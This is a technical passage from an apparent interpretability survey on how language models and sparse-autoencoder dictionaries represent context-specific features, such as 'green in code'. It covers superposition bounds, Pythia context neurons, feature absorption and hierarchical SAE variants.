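| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Without any context, a very strong general feature can still push the threshold neuron past its threshold, but the product stays at zero. However, two negative inputs give a positive product. SwiGLU weakens this effect but does not remove it, because σ is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) therefore distinguish four sign combinations of the two inputs in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons. They report that the same neuron sometimes has quite different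 functions in different combinations. A list of the texts with the highest activations could mix two of these functions.

A bilinear layer has the advantage that one can calculate from its weights alone how any two features interact. Choose an output direction u, such as the one for green in code. The layer's output along u is

u · MLP(x) = Σₖ (u · oₖ)(wₖ · x)(vₖ · x) = xᵀBx

where B is a fixed matrix, the sum of (u · oₖ) wₖvₖᵀ over all neurons. If x contains green with strength g along direction p and code with strength c along direction q, then x = gp + cq and

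xᵀBx = g² pᵀBp + c² qᵀBq + gc (pᵀBq + qᵀBp)

The last bracket measures how strongly green and code together produce the output. It contains only weights and feature directions, so a researcher could compute it for every pair of features without running the model on any text. This is impossible with ReLU, because the effect of green on a neuron depends on whether the other inputs have already pushed the neuron past its threshold. Even for a bilinear layer, the researcher has to know the feature directions and needs text to find out which features occur together. Models also rescale the stream before each MLP, which changes the size of the terms from input to input.

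### Sharing neurons among many combinations

A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. Pythia-6.9B has about 524,000 neurons across all its layers, so one neuron per pair would use nearly all of them. Real models have far more features. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained about twelve million interpretable ones, which form some 72 trillion pairs.

Hänni and colleagues showed that neurons can be shared if few features are active at once. In their construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 from a random subset of the features, a weight of 0 from the rest, and a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are active. The average activation of all the neurons that have both green and code in their subsets indicates whether both features are present.

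For example, with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, if each neuron includes each feature with probability 0.05, about 25 neurons will include both green and code. When both features are active, all 25 neurons have an activation of 1, so their average is 1. If the text is about a green object in physics, green and physics are active but code is not. Only about 1.25 of the 25 neurons also include physics. These activate by mistake, but the average is only 0.05. If two unrelated features are active instead, the expected average is 0.0025. The 10,000 neurons can therefore cover all 499,500 pairs of features, which is about 50 times as many pairs as neurons.

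These are averages, and with so many pairs, a few will by chance have too few neurons or too many mistakes. Guaranteeing that every pair works requires more neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error ε, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the input features are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

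Such results describe what happens as the number of features becomes very large, and they can be misleading at realistic sizes. Here the logarithm of the number of features is raised to the eighth power. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. For a thousand features it is about 97 million, far more than the number of pairs of features. The theorem establishes that sharing is possible in principle, but not how many combinations a real layer can compute.

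The errors also accumulate if several layers use the construction in turn. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate these layers with error-correction layers, which push each value back towards 0 or 1 but double the number of layers. With F features in each layer, the resulting network needs roughly F^(2/3) neurons per layer and works for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

### Limits on the number of combinations

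Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to bound the number of neurons per layer needed to compute an arbitrary set of combinations. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of P pairs by changing only its parameters. There are at least P! such lists, because any P pairs can be put in P! orders. Each list needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold about P log P bits. A network with n neurons per layer, a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per parameter has about n² bits. So n must be at least on the order of √(P log P), and the number of combinations cannot exceed the order of n²/log n. The bound still holds if the network may give wrong answers on a limited share of the relevant inputs.

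They also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with about √P log P neurons. Its outputs are exact, so any number of these networks can be chained without accumulating errors. The basic version assumes that at most two features are active at once. If v features can be active, the number of neurons grows by a factor on the order of v2ᵛ times a logarithm, which is already large for v = 20.

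| Work | Task | Neurons, ignoring constants | Number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of F features, each feature with its own input | log⁸F / ε² | Fixed |
| Hänni and colleagues | All pairs of F features, inputs in superposition | √F / ε², times logarithms | Fixed |
| Adler and Shavit | Any chosen list of P pairs, construction | √P log P | At most two |
| Adler and Shavit | Any chosen list of P pairs, lower bound | √(P log P) | Two |

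As Shi and colleagues explain, the lower bound and the result from Hänni and colleagues apply to different tasks. They seem to contradict each other because all pairs of F features amount to about F²/2 combinations, for which the lower bound requires more than F neurons, yet Hänni and colleagues need only about √F. But "compute all pairs" is a single fixed task, so the parameters do not have to specify which pairs to compute. A particular pair is chosen only when someone reads it out, and the neuron count does not include the weights for that readout. A language model is probably closer to the task with a chosen list, because it needs to compute green in code but not most other pairs.

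Both results contrast with storage alone, where a layer can hold P features in a number of dimensions proportional to log P, provided that few are active at once. For a million combinations, log₂ P is only about 20, while √(P log₂ P) is about 4,500. A layer can therefore store many more context-specific features than it could compute by itself. However, the bounds apply to architectures that can handle any list, and a highly regular list might need fewer neurons.

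Adler and Shavit also found that the best method depends on how many combinations each input takes part in, which they call its feature influence. Their construction gives inputs with low influence a separate set of neurons for each combination, and handles inputs with high influence through a shared code. Low influence means at most P^(1/4) combinations, which is about 32 if P is a million. They expect most real situations to fall in the low-influence case, but contexts may be an exception, because a context such as German or computer code could easily combine with hundreds of items.

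### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for such weights in small trained networks. Their main example is a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons that has to report whether any of eight particular pairs of inputs is present.

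After training, the two inputs in a pair had nearly identical weights to all the neurons that count as evidence for a "yes". For example, paired inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these neurons had a negative bias, so it activated only when its total weighted input exceeded a threshold. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs and shared only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produced a much weaker signal. Another neuron, with a negative output weight, cancelled much of this false signal. Adler and colleagues call the set of neurons that a pair shares a feature channel. An input that belongs to several combinations is connected to the channel of each one.

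On this account, the features for green and code would share one set of MLP neurons, while green and environmental politics would share a different set. The features that the model combines could then be identified from the weights alone. This worked in the toy networks, where matching each input to the other input with the most similar pattern of absolute weights recovered nearly every pair, as long as the network had seen enough examples to learn the task.

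The network had enough neurons to give each of the eight pairs its own, but it learned overlapping channels instead. Adler and colleagues suggest that many more solutions have overlap, so training is more likely to find one. In a harder test with combinations of four inputs, errors began when the number of combinations reached the number of neurons. That is far below the theoretical limit of about n²/log n, although the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

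Training on all pairs at once gives another solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairs of 100 features, with exactly three features active at a time. The theoretical construction has mostly zero weights, but in the trained network every neuron responded to every feature. Each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

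For any pair of features, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights: ++, +−, −+ and −−. With a bias of 0.05, their activations are as follows.

| Active features | ++ | +− | −+ | −− | 4 × [(++) + (−−) − (+−) − (−+)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
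| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the combination of the two features. A later layer can read this combination from the differences between the groups, even though no single neuron detects it. Other active features add noise, which averages out over the many neurons in each group.

When the features were less sparse, with ten or more of the 100 active, training increasingly led to worse solutions, especially in narrow layers. One such solution was roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two features, which means that the network was adding the features instead of computing their combination.

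The loss function can also matter. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons was trained to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. When training minimised the squared error, the network applied ReLU to only half of the features. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and approximated ReLU for all 100. Language models are trained with yet another loss, so none of these toy results transfers directly.

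Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights already contains all pairwise combinations of features in readable form. A probe could therefore find the combination "green in code" in a layer that never learned it. Showing that the model uses the combination requires changing it and observing the effect on later layers.

### Shared neurons and context neurons in Pythia

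Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence from real language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained probes on Pythia models of different sizes, and each probe could use only a few neurons. One experiment used 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Here "security" is the item and "social" is its context.

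In one layer of the billion-parameter model, three neurons responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. These phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. The theoretical constructions rely on the same averaging. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers had large input weights and strongly negative biases, as one would expect of threshold neurons that each help detect many combinations.

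Shafran and colleagues found similar sharing among related features in more recent models. They decomposed MLP activations into groups of neurons that are active together. The features for different weekdays shared a core group of neurons, and each feature also had its own neurons that promoted or suppressed that particular day. The core neurons thus write a vector common to all weekdays, and the others write what distinguishes Monday from Tuesday. A general feature and its context-specific version could be related in the same way, although weekdays are different items rather than one item in different contexts.

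Contexts often had their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only in French text, in code written in the language Go, or in patent documents. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) by 8% on average on French text and left other text almost unaffected. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

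The smaller effect could mean that large models spread a context over more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models can also replace a broad feature with narrower ones. For instance, a neuron for words in capital letters might be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Those would be context-specific features in the model's own neurons, without any dictionary.

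### The contextual n-gram circuit

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced what one of these context neurons does, a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model (number 669 in layer 3). They found that later neurons detect the beginning of a common German n-gram, a short sequence of tokens, and promote the token that completes it, but only if the German neuron is active. In the terms used above, the n-gram is g and German is c.

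To measure the neuron's importance, the researchers fixed its activation at its average value on English text. In the fully trained model, this raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. They then separated the neuron's direct and indirect effects on the output. To measure the direct effect, they changed the neuron but kept all later layers at their normal activations, so only its own contribution to the output scores changed. To measure the indirect effect, they did the reverse.

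Both routes mattered for German text in general. Through the direct route, the neuron promotes common German tokens regardless of the preceding words, so the context has a purely additive effect. The indirect route passes through the later neurons and includes the combination of the context with the n-gram. The researchers tested the indirect route on 189 German trigrams (sequences of three tokens), each placed after 20 random common German tokens so that the preceding text indicated only the language. Holding the German neuron's activation fixed more than doubled the loss on these trigrams, almost entirely through the indirect route.

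Quirke and colleagues had selected trigrams that depended strongly on the neuron, so the doubling is not typical of German n-grams. Each trigram seems to be spread over several neurons, as "social security" is, and they did not find one later neuron per trigram.

The Pythia project saved copies of its models throughout training, so the researchers could follow how the circuit formed. By about checkpoint 10, the model had learned to predict the trigrams, and the German neuron had begun to distinguish German from English. But fixing the neuron had almost no effect on the trigram predictions until about checkpoint 30. The predictions then gradually became more dependent on the neuron over the rest of training. On ordinary German text, the effect of fixing the neuron rose from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100.

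Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit because it connects parts that had already formed separately. For these trigrams, the model first had a general mechanism that worked without the German neuron, and weights later made it conditional on the context.

The reason for this is unclear, since the model's predictions for the trigrams hardly improved after the early jump. The researchers speculate that the connection reduces interference. There are many n-grams and each is rare, so they probably share neurons, and unrelated text can partly activate those neurons. If the later neurons also require a German context, English text can no longer activate them. The benefit would then be slightly better predictions for other languages, which the loss on German trigrams cannot measure.

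Early training produced many other context neurons that did not last. At some point, 229 neurons distinguished German from English well, but most of them stopped doing so between checkpoints 10 and 15, and removing them had little effect on the loss. They appeared suddenly while the learning rate, which scales each weight update, was still rising, so the learning rate schedule may partly explain their sudden appearance.

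Later research suggests the n-gram part of the circuit is common, although it does not repeat the test with the German neuron. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work on OPT, another open model series, that found neurons that respond to only a few specific n-grams, with more of them in larger models. It also cites a study that found circuits for two-token sequences in Pythia. The evidence for the gradual link from a context neuron to an existing n-gram detector comes mainly from one neuron in one 70-million-parameter model.

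## Whether the specific feature belongs to the model or to the dictionary

Quirke and colleagues found the German circuit in the model's own neurons. Most known context-specific features come from dictionaries, though. A dictionary has its own nonlinear function, so it can combine a thing with its context even if the model never does.

### How a dictionary can create a combination

Suppose a model represents green as g = (1, 0) and computer code as c = (0, 1), and simply adds the two vectors when both are present. An SAE feature with encoder vector (1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5 then has these activations:

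| Text | Model's activation vector | Dot product with (1, 1) | Feature's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Green in prose | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Code without green | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Green in code | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |

The feature is active only for green in code, and with the decoder vector (2, 2) it reconstructs the activation vector (1, 1) exactly. Anyone who read the texts that activate it would label it "green in code". But the model stores only a sum, with no interaction term. The feature performs the same calculation as a threshold neuron in the model would, but it does so in the SAE, which is not part of the model.

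A single encoder vector and threshold can pick out a group of activation vectors if a flat boundary separates the group from the rest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that this is possible exactly when the smallest convex region around the group does not touch the smallest convex region around everything else. In the example, (1, 1) meets this condition because it lies outside the triangle formed by the other three vectors. The condition would fail if green and code each sometimes occurred alone at double strength, because (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2).

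The theorem shows that such a feature can exist, and the sparsity penalty favors it during training. If all decoder vectors have length 1, separate features for green and code each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points along (1, 1) gives an equally good reconstruction with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no such penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. In a TopK SAE, the single feature counts once toward that limit, while the separate features count twice.

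A dictionary usually has to be larger to have separate features for combinations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active for every object. A larger one could have nine, one for each coloured shape, with only one active. This would explain why larger dictionaries of the same model contain more context-specific features.

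With two colours and two shapes, a dictionary that lists colours and shapes separately needs four features, and so does one that lists their combinations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, uses this case to distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Later layers might use colour and shape separately even if the dictionary lists only blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. We cannot tell from one layer's activations alone which description matches the model's computation.

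A dictionary of combinations is not always sparser. If three items and three contexts were active at once, a dictionary of pairs would need nine active features, while a dictionary of separate features would need only six. The discussion of the Apollo post includes this kind of case, but notes that the model need not use whichever description is sparser. Colours in code are more like the coloured shapes, since a token usually refers to one colour and appears in one kind of text.

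### Feature absorption

A dictionary can also misrepresent a specific feature that does have its own direction in the model. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced this error to pairs of features in which one implies the other. A context-specific feature always implies its general feature, as "green in code" implies "green".

Their main example is the word "short", which implies the more general feature "starts with S". The table compares the dictionary we would want with the one that training favours.

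| Dictionary | Feature | Active when | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | General | The word starts with S | S |
| Without absorption | Specific | The word is "short" | short |
| With absorption | General | The word starts with S but is not "short" | S |
| With absorption | Specific | The word is "short" | short + S |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. With absorption, however, the specific feature's decoder vector includes the general direction, so only that feature is active on "short". Nobody would guess from the general feature's label that it is inactive there.

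Chanin and colleagues reproduced the error with artificial data. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four features on 100 million samples, each the sum of the active features' directions. One feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still 5% of the time. The SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. Absorption therefore does not require superposition or noisy data.

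Partial absorption already lowers the penalty, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove. Suppose the general and specific features both have strength 1, and a share α of the general one moves into the specific feature. The activations on that text then sum to

(1 − α) + √(α² + 1)

The penalty is 2 without absorption, about 1.62 when half of the general feature has moved, and 1.41 when all of it has. Each small step towards absorption reduces the penalty, so gradual training can reach full absorption.

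To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then compared each probe with the most similar feature in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models. No SAE performed as well as the probes. In the sparser SAEs, first-letter features were seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In the less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer of the right words but were more often active on the wrong ones.

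One SAE for layer 3 had a feature that detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. As in the parent-plus-offset form, a low cosine similarity did not mean that the general feature was missing.

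The researchers then removed the "short" feature's contribution, which greatly reduced the model's score for S relative to the other letters. When they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from the feature's decoder vector, the effect was no longer significant. The model was using the general direction to spell the word, even though the dictionary's general feature was inactive.

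To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues defined

absorption rate = cases of absorption / words that the probe classifies correctly

They first allowed for feature splitting. If a dictionary had separate features for capital and lower-case L, for instance, both had to be inactive. A word counted as a case of absorption if the probe still classified it correctly and one other feature had by far the largest effect on the spelling. That feature's decoder vector also needed a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

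Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, with no clear trend across layers. The measure probably misses cases, because it doesn't count those where the general feature weakens but stays active, or where several features share the absorbed direction. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma, where attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt. A first letter is a property of a word, not of its context, so the absorption rate could be quite different for pairs such as "green" and "green in code".

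### Specific features as sums of general ones

Leask and colleagues tested more broadly whether the features of a large dictionary consist of simpler parts. They took an SAE with 49,152 features, trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and trained a second SAE on its decoder vectors. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder vector.

For instance, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such lists make sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it which of five SAE features they belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing.

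The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on the model. When the researchers replaced each meta-SAE feature with its closest match from a small SAE, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many features in the large dictionary are therefore approximately sums of features from a small one, as one would expect if the sparsity penalty had created these large-dictionary features.

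But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The rest could include directions that belong to one combination alone, or the meta-SAE may have been too small and sparse to capture it. Absorption could also produce this result even if the model had a separate direction for Einstein, because it would add the directions for scientists and Germany to the decoder vector, where the meta-SAE would find them. The result therefore shows that the dictionary's features can be split into smaller parts, but not that the model only adds general features together.

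In another experiment in the same paper, Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also contain new information. They added features from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768, one at a time. If a feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction. If its similarity to an existing feature was above 0.7, adding it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. One feature without a counterpart was for the phrase "make sure". On texts with this phrase, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

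Some of the redundant features each closely matched several features in the smaller dictionary. A feature for a combination like "blue square" would do this, whereas ordinary feature splitting would produce several specific features that match the same general one.

### Do distinct effects make a feature real?

Some readers of Bricken and colleagues' results reply that features for a word in a specific context are real because each has its own effect on the output. On this view, a feature for "the" in materials science is a direction that raises the scores of words like "magnetic" and "scattering". It is active wherever raising those scores helps predict the next word, which is mostly in papers on materials science.

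This explains why the feature's activating texts are so peculiar, but a combination created by the dictionary would also promote its own list of words. Its effect on the scores would be the sum of the general feature's effect and the context's effect, as in any compositional code. The argument works only if the specific feature's effect differs from that sum. In a model with several layers, a feature also acts through later layers, so its direct effect on the scores may be only a small part of its total effect.

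Another participant in the discussion of the Apollo post argues that it does not matter whether the model uses "red" or the two features "red square" and "red circle". Those two cover everything red in that example, so their combined influence on a later feature should be the same as that of "red".

That works as a description of the cases the dictionary covers, but it is less helpful for predicting what the model will do with a red triangle, for which the dictionary has no feature. If the model reads the colour separately, it should treat the triangle like any other red object. Editing is also harder, because suppressing red requires finding every feature that includes it.

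### Dictionaries built for hierarchy

Several new types of SAE try to represent a general feature and its specific versions separately. Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE in 2025, which uses nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations alone, then a larger one that includes it has to do the same, and so on. Suppose the general feature is in the smallest dictionary and the specific one is not. If the general feature then fails to activate where it should, the smallest dictionary makes a reconstruction error that no other feature can repair.

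Jin and colleagues keep a single dictionary but add a penalty, called C2R, computed over a batch of texts. The method pairs each feature with the one whose decoder vector is most similar. For each feature in the pair, it takes the square root of the sum of squared activations across the batch. It then adds the two results and penalises the sum in proportion to the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors.

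An example with the frequencies from the absorption experiment shows why this helps. Suppose the general feature is present in 25 of 100 texts and the specific feature in 5 of those 25, always with strength 1.

| Dictionary | Sum of all activations | Sum of the two batch totals |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 |
| With absorption | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.07 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |

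Absorption lowers the usual penalty but raises the batch totals. Weighting by cosine similarity increases the difference, because the decoder vectors are perpendicular without absorption but overlap when it occurs. Jin and colleagues' guarantee that the weighted penalty discourages absorption requires a condition on the relative strengths of the two features, which held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs in their SAEs.

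They compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features per SAE and five training runs per method. Batch TopK is a version of the TopK SAE that limits the number of active features across a whole batch. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder vectors directly.

| Method | Absorption rate | Average highest cosine similarity to another feature | Output preservation (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
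| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

C2R reduced absorption by about two thirds and had the least overlap between features. The Matryoshka SAE had a lower absorption rate, with slightly worse reconstruction, although Jin and colleagues credit C2R with the best absorption score in this comparison.

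Cao, Nhat and colleagues' *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the hierarchy explicit by assigning each specific feature to a general one and letting it be active only when the general one is. Like the Matryoshka SAE, it has to reconstruct the activations from the general features alone and then again with the specific ones added. If a general feature failed to activate on some inputs, its specific features would be inactive on those inputs too, so absorption would no longer offer an advantage.

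Cao and colleagues also showed that shared activity is not enough to identify a general feature and its specific version. In one example, a feature for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They therefore required both features' decoder vectors to align with a probe trained to detect the specific feature. By this standard, the Tree SAE learned substantially more valid pairs from GPT-2 Small than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

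The Tree SAE avoided absorption about as well as the Matryoshka SAE and reconstructed the activations better, but its features overlapped slightly more. Many of its features were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the alignment test.

All these methods assume something about how features should be related. A tree will arrange features into general and specific ones whether or not the model does. C2R could make the opposite mistake. Jin and colleagues warn that it may suppress real features whose decoder vectors partly overlap, and a feature for green in code might well overlap with the one for green. Less absorption makes a dictionary easier to interpret, but does not by itself show that the dictionary matches the model.

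### How the model responds to candidate directions

Another approach tests whether the model treats some directions differently from others. If models correct the errors that superposition causes without suppressing the features, their later layers should be more sensitive to changes along feature directions than to changes along mixtures of those directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

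The researchers changed the residual stream at layer 2 and measured how far it moved at the second-to-last layer. Small changes had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. They rotated the activation vector towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, until the effect passed a set threshold. They did this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two, and took the median over 30 short prompts.

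Let x₁ and x₂ be the sizes of change needed along each direction alone, measured by the sine of the rotation angle. For a mixture that just reaches the threshold, let y₁ and y₂ be its components. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(y₁/x₁)^p + (y₂/x₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, a mixture of the two directions works as well as either one alone, after adjusting for their different sensitivities, but if p is above 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. Superposition requires the model to single out more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, which would be possible only if p is above 2.

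The median exponent was 2.30 for candidate directions computed as the difference between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was 2.19 for decoder vectors of very active SAE features, and 2.16 for directions that an optimiser had chosen for their large effect on later layers. For random directions and other controls, it was close to 2. The result for matched prompts held in six models from different developers. In an artificial network with known features, the exponent was also above 2 for the true feature directions, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from those directions.

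The effect is small. At an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same impact. The plateaus might also have another cause, such as later layers generally pushing unusual activations back towards typical ones. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents, the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent is probably necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

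They did not compare general features with context-specific ones, although the method could be adapted to do so. If green in code is a mixture of green and code, the model should be less sensitive to it than to either part. If it has its own direction, the model should be more sensitive to that direction than to its mixtures with other features. The SAE features in the experiment were among the most frequently active ones, so they were probably more general than a feature for green in code.

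### Tests that separate the cases

A specific feature in a dictionary could correspond to three different situations in the model, and they predict different measurements.

| Measurement | The model has only a sum | The model has a separate direction, with absorption | The model has a separate direction, without absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary's general feature on green in code | Silent if the combination replaces it | Silent | Active |
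| Specific decoder vector | Green + code | Green + the separate direction | The separate direction |
| Interaction in the model's activations | Zero | Not zero | Not zero |

Researchers can measure the interaction without a dictionary. For two items and two contexts, they only need to combine the four average activation vectors:

M[green, code] − M[green, prose] − M[red, code] + M[red, prose]

For a plain sum, the result is zero. In the example at the start of this section, with no colour as the alternative to red, it is (1, 1) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) + (0, 0) = (0, 0). The same calculation on an MLP's input and output can show whether that layer creates the combination. But a small interaction is weak evidence, because nonlinear functions produce one even when the network doesn't use it.

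Switching to a different dictionary is less conclusive. Transcoders and crosscoders use more information about the model than an SAE does, but they also have sparsity penalties, and Apollo agrees in the discussion of its post that the basic versions of both have similar problems. If an SAE and a transcoder both contain a feature for green in code, the feature may still be an artifact of the dictionaries.

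A clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature belongs to the model either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that standard interpretability scores fail to separate SAEs trained on real models from SAEs trained on models with random weights. A useful control is to train the same dictionary on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If this produces equally convincing features for words in context, the labels are little evidence of what the model has learned.

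The most direct test changes the model's activations. Researchers can split the specific feature's decoder vector into a part in the span of the green and code directions and a remainder, then remove only the remainder's direction from the residual stream. If this changes how the model handles green in code but not green in prose or red in code, the model probably uses a direction specific to the pair. Such tests can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing part of an activation can have the intended effect on behaviour without revealing how the model normally produces that behaviour.

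A negative result applies only to the layer under study. The model may add the green and code features at that layer and combine them in a later MLP. The specific feature would then belong to the model, but the dictionary would contain it at an earlier layer than the one that computes it.

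## Comparing the decoder vectors of earlier general and later specific features

If a later MLP combines green with code, a comparison across layers should reveal what the model added. A dictionary for an early layer might contain a general feature for green, and a dictionary for a layer further on might contain one for green in code. The part of the later decoder vector that the general feature does not explain is a direction that something in between may have written. The full comparison has five steps:

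1. Pair an upstream general feature with a downstream specific one.
2. Estimate which direction the general feature has at the downstream layer, since directions drift between layers.
3. Subtract the part of the specific decoder vector that lies along that direction, which leaves the remainder vector.
4. Find the neurons and attention heads between the two layers that write along the remainder vector.
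5. Ablate them, which means removing their contribution, and check whether the model loses the specific feature but keeps the general one.

Tools exist for most of these steps, but nobody appears to have published all five for a general feature and its context-specific version.

### Subtracting the shared part

SAEs usually give every decoder vector a length of 1. Let d_general be the general feature's direction at the downstream layer, also with length 1, and let d_specific be the specific feature's decoder vector. Then

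remainder = d_specific − (d_specific · d_general) d_general

Suppose that

d_specific = 0.8 d_general + 0.6 u

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to d_general. The specific vector has length 1 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity to the general vector is 0.8, and the remainder vector is 0.6u. In general, a cosine similarity of c leaves a remainder of length √(1 − c²), which can be surprisingly long. Even at a similarity of 0.95, its length is 0.31.

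Without the subtraction, it is easy to pick the wrong neurons. Compare a neuron that writes along the general direction with one that writes along u:

| Neuron writes along | Cosine similarity to d_specific | Cosine similarity to u |
|---|---|---|
| d_general | 0.8 | 0 |
| u | 0.6 | 1 |

The neuron that only strengthens green adds nothing specific to code, but it is more similar to the feature for green in code than the other neuron is. Only the comparison with u identifies the other neuron.

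Using encoder vectors for this comparison would be misleading. Cao and colleagues derived that, within one SAE, training gives a specific feature an encoder vector of roughly d_specific − k d_general, where d_specific and d_general are the two features' decoder vectors and k is their overlap. This is the remainder vector, which is nearly perpendicular to d_general, so comparing it with d_general would make the features look unrelated. The derivation ignores terms in k², so it is accurate only for overlaps well below the 0.8 in the example.

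### Pairing features in different layers

SAE Match is an early method for pairing the features of two layers. It searches for the one-to-one pairing that minimises the total squared difference between the features' weights, and it requires only the SAEs, not text. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) applied it mainly to the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2.

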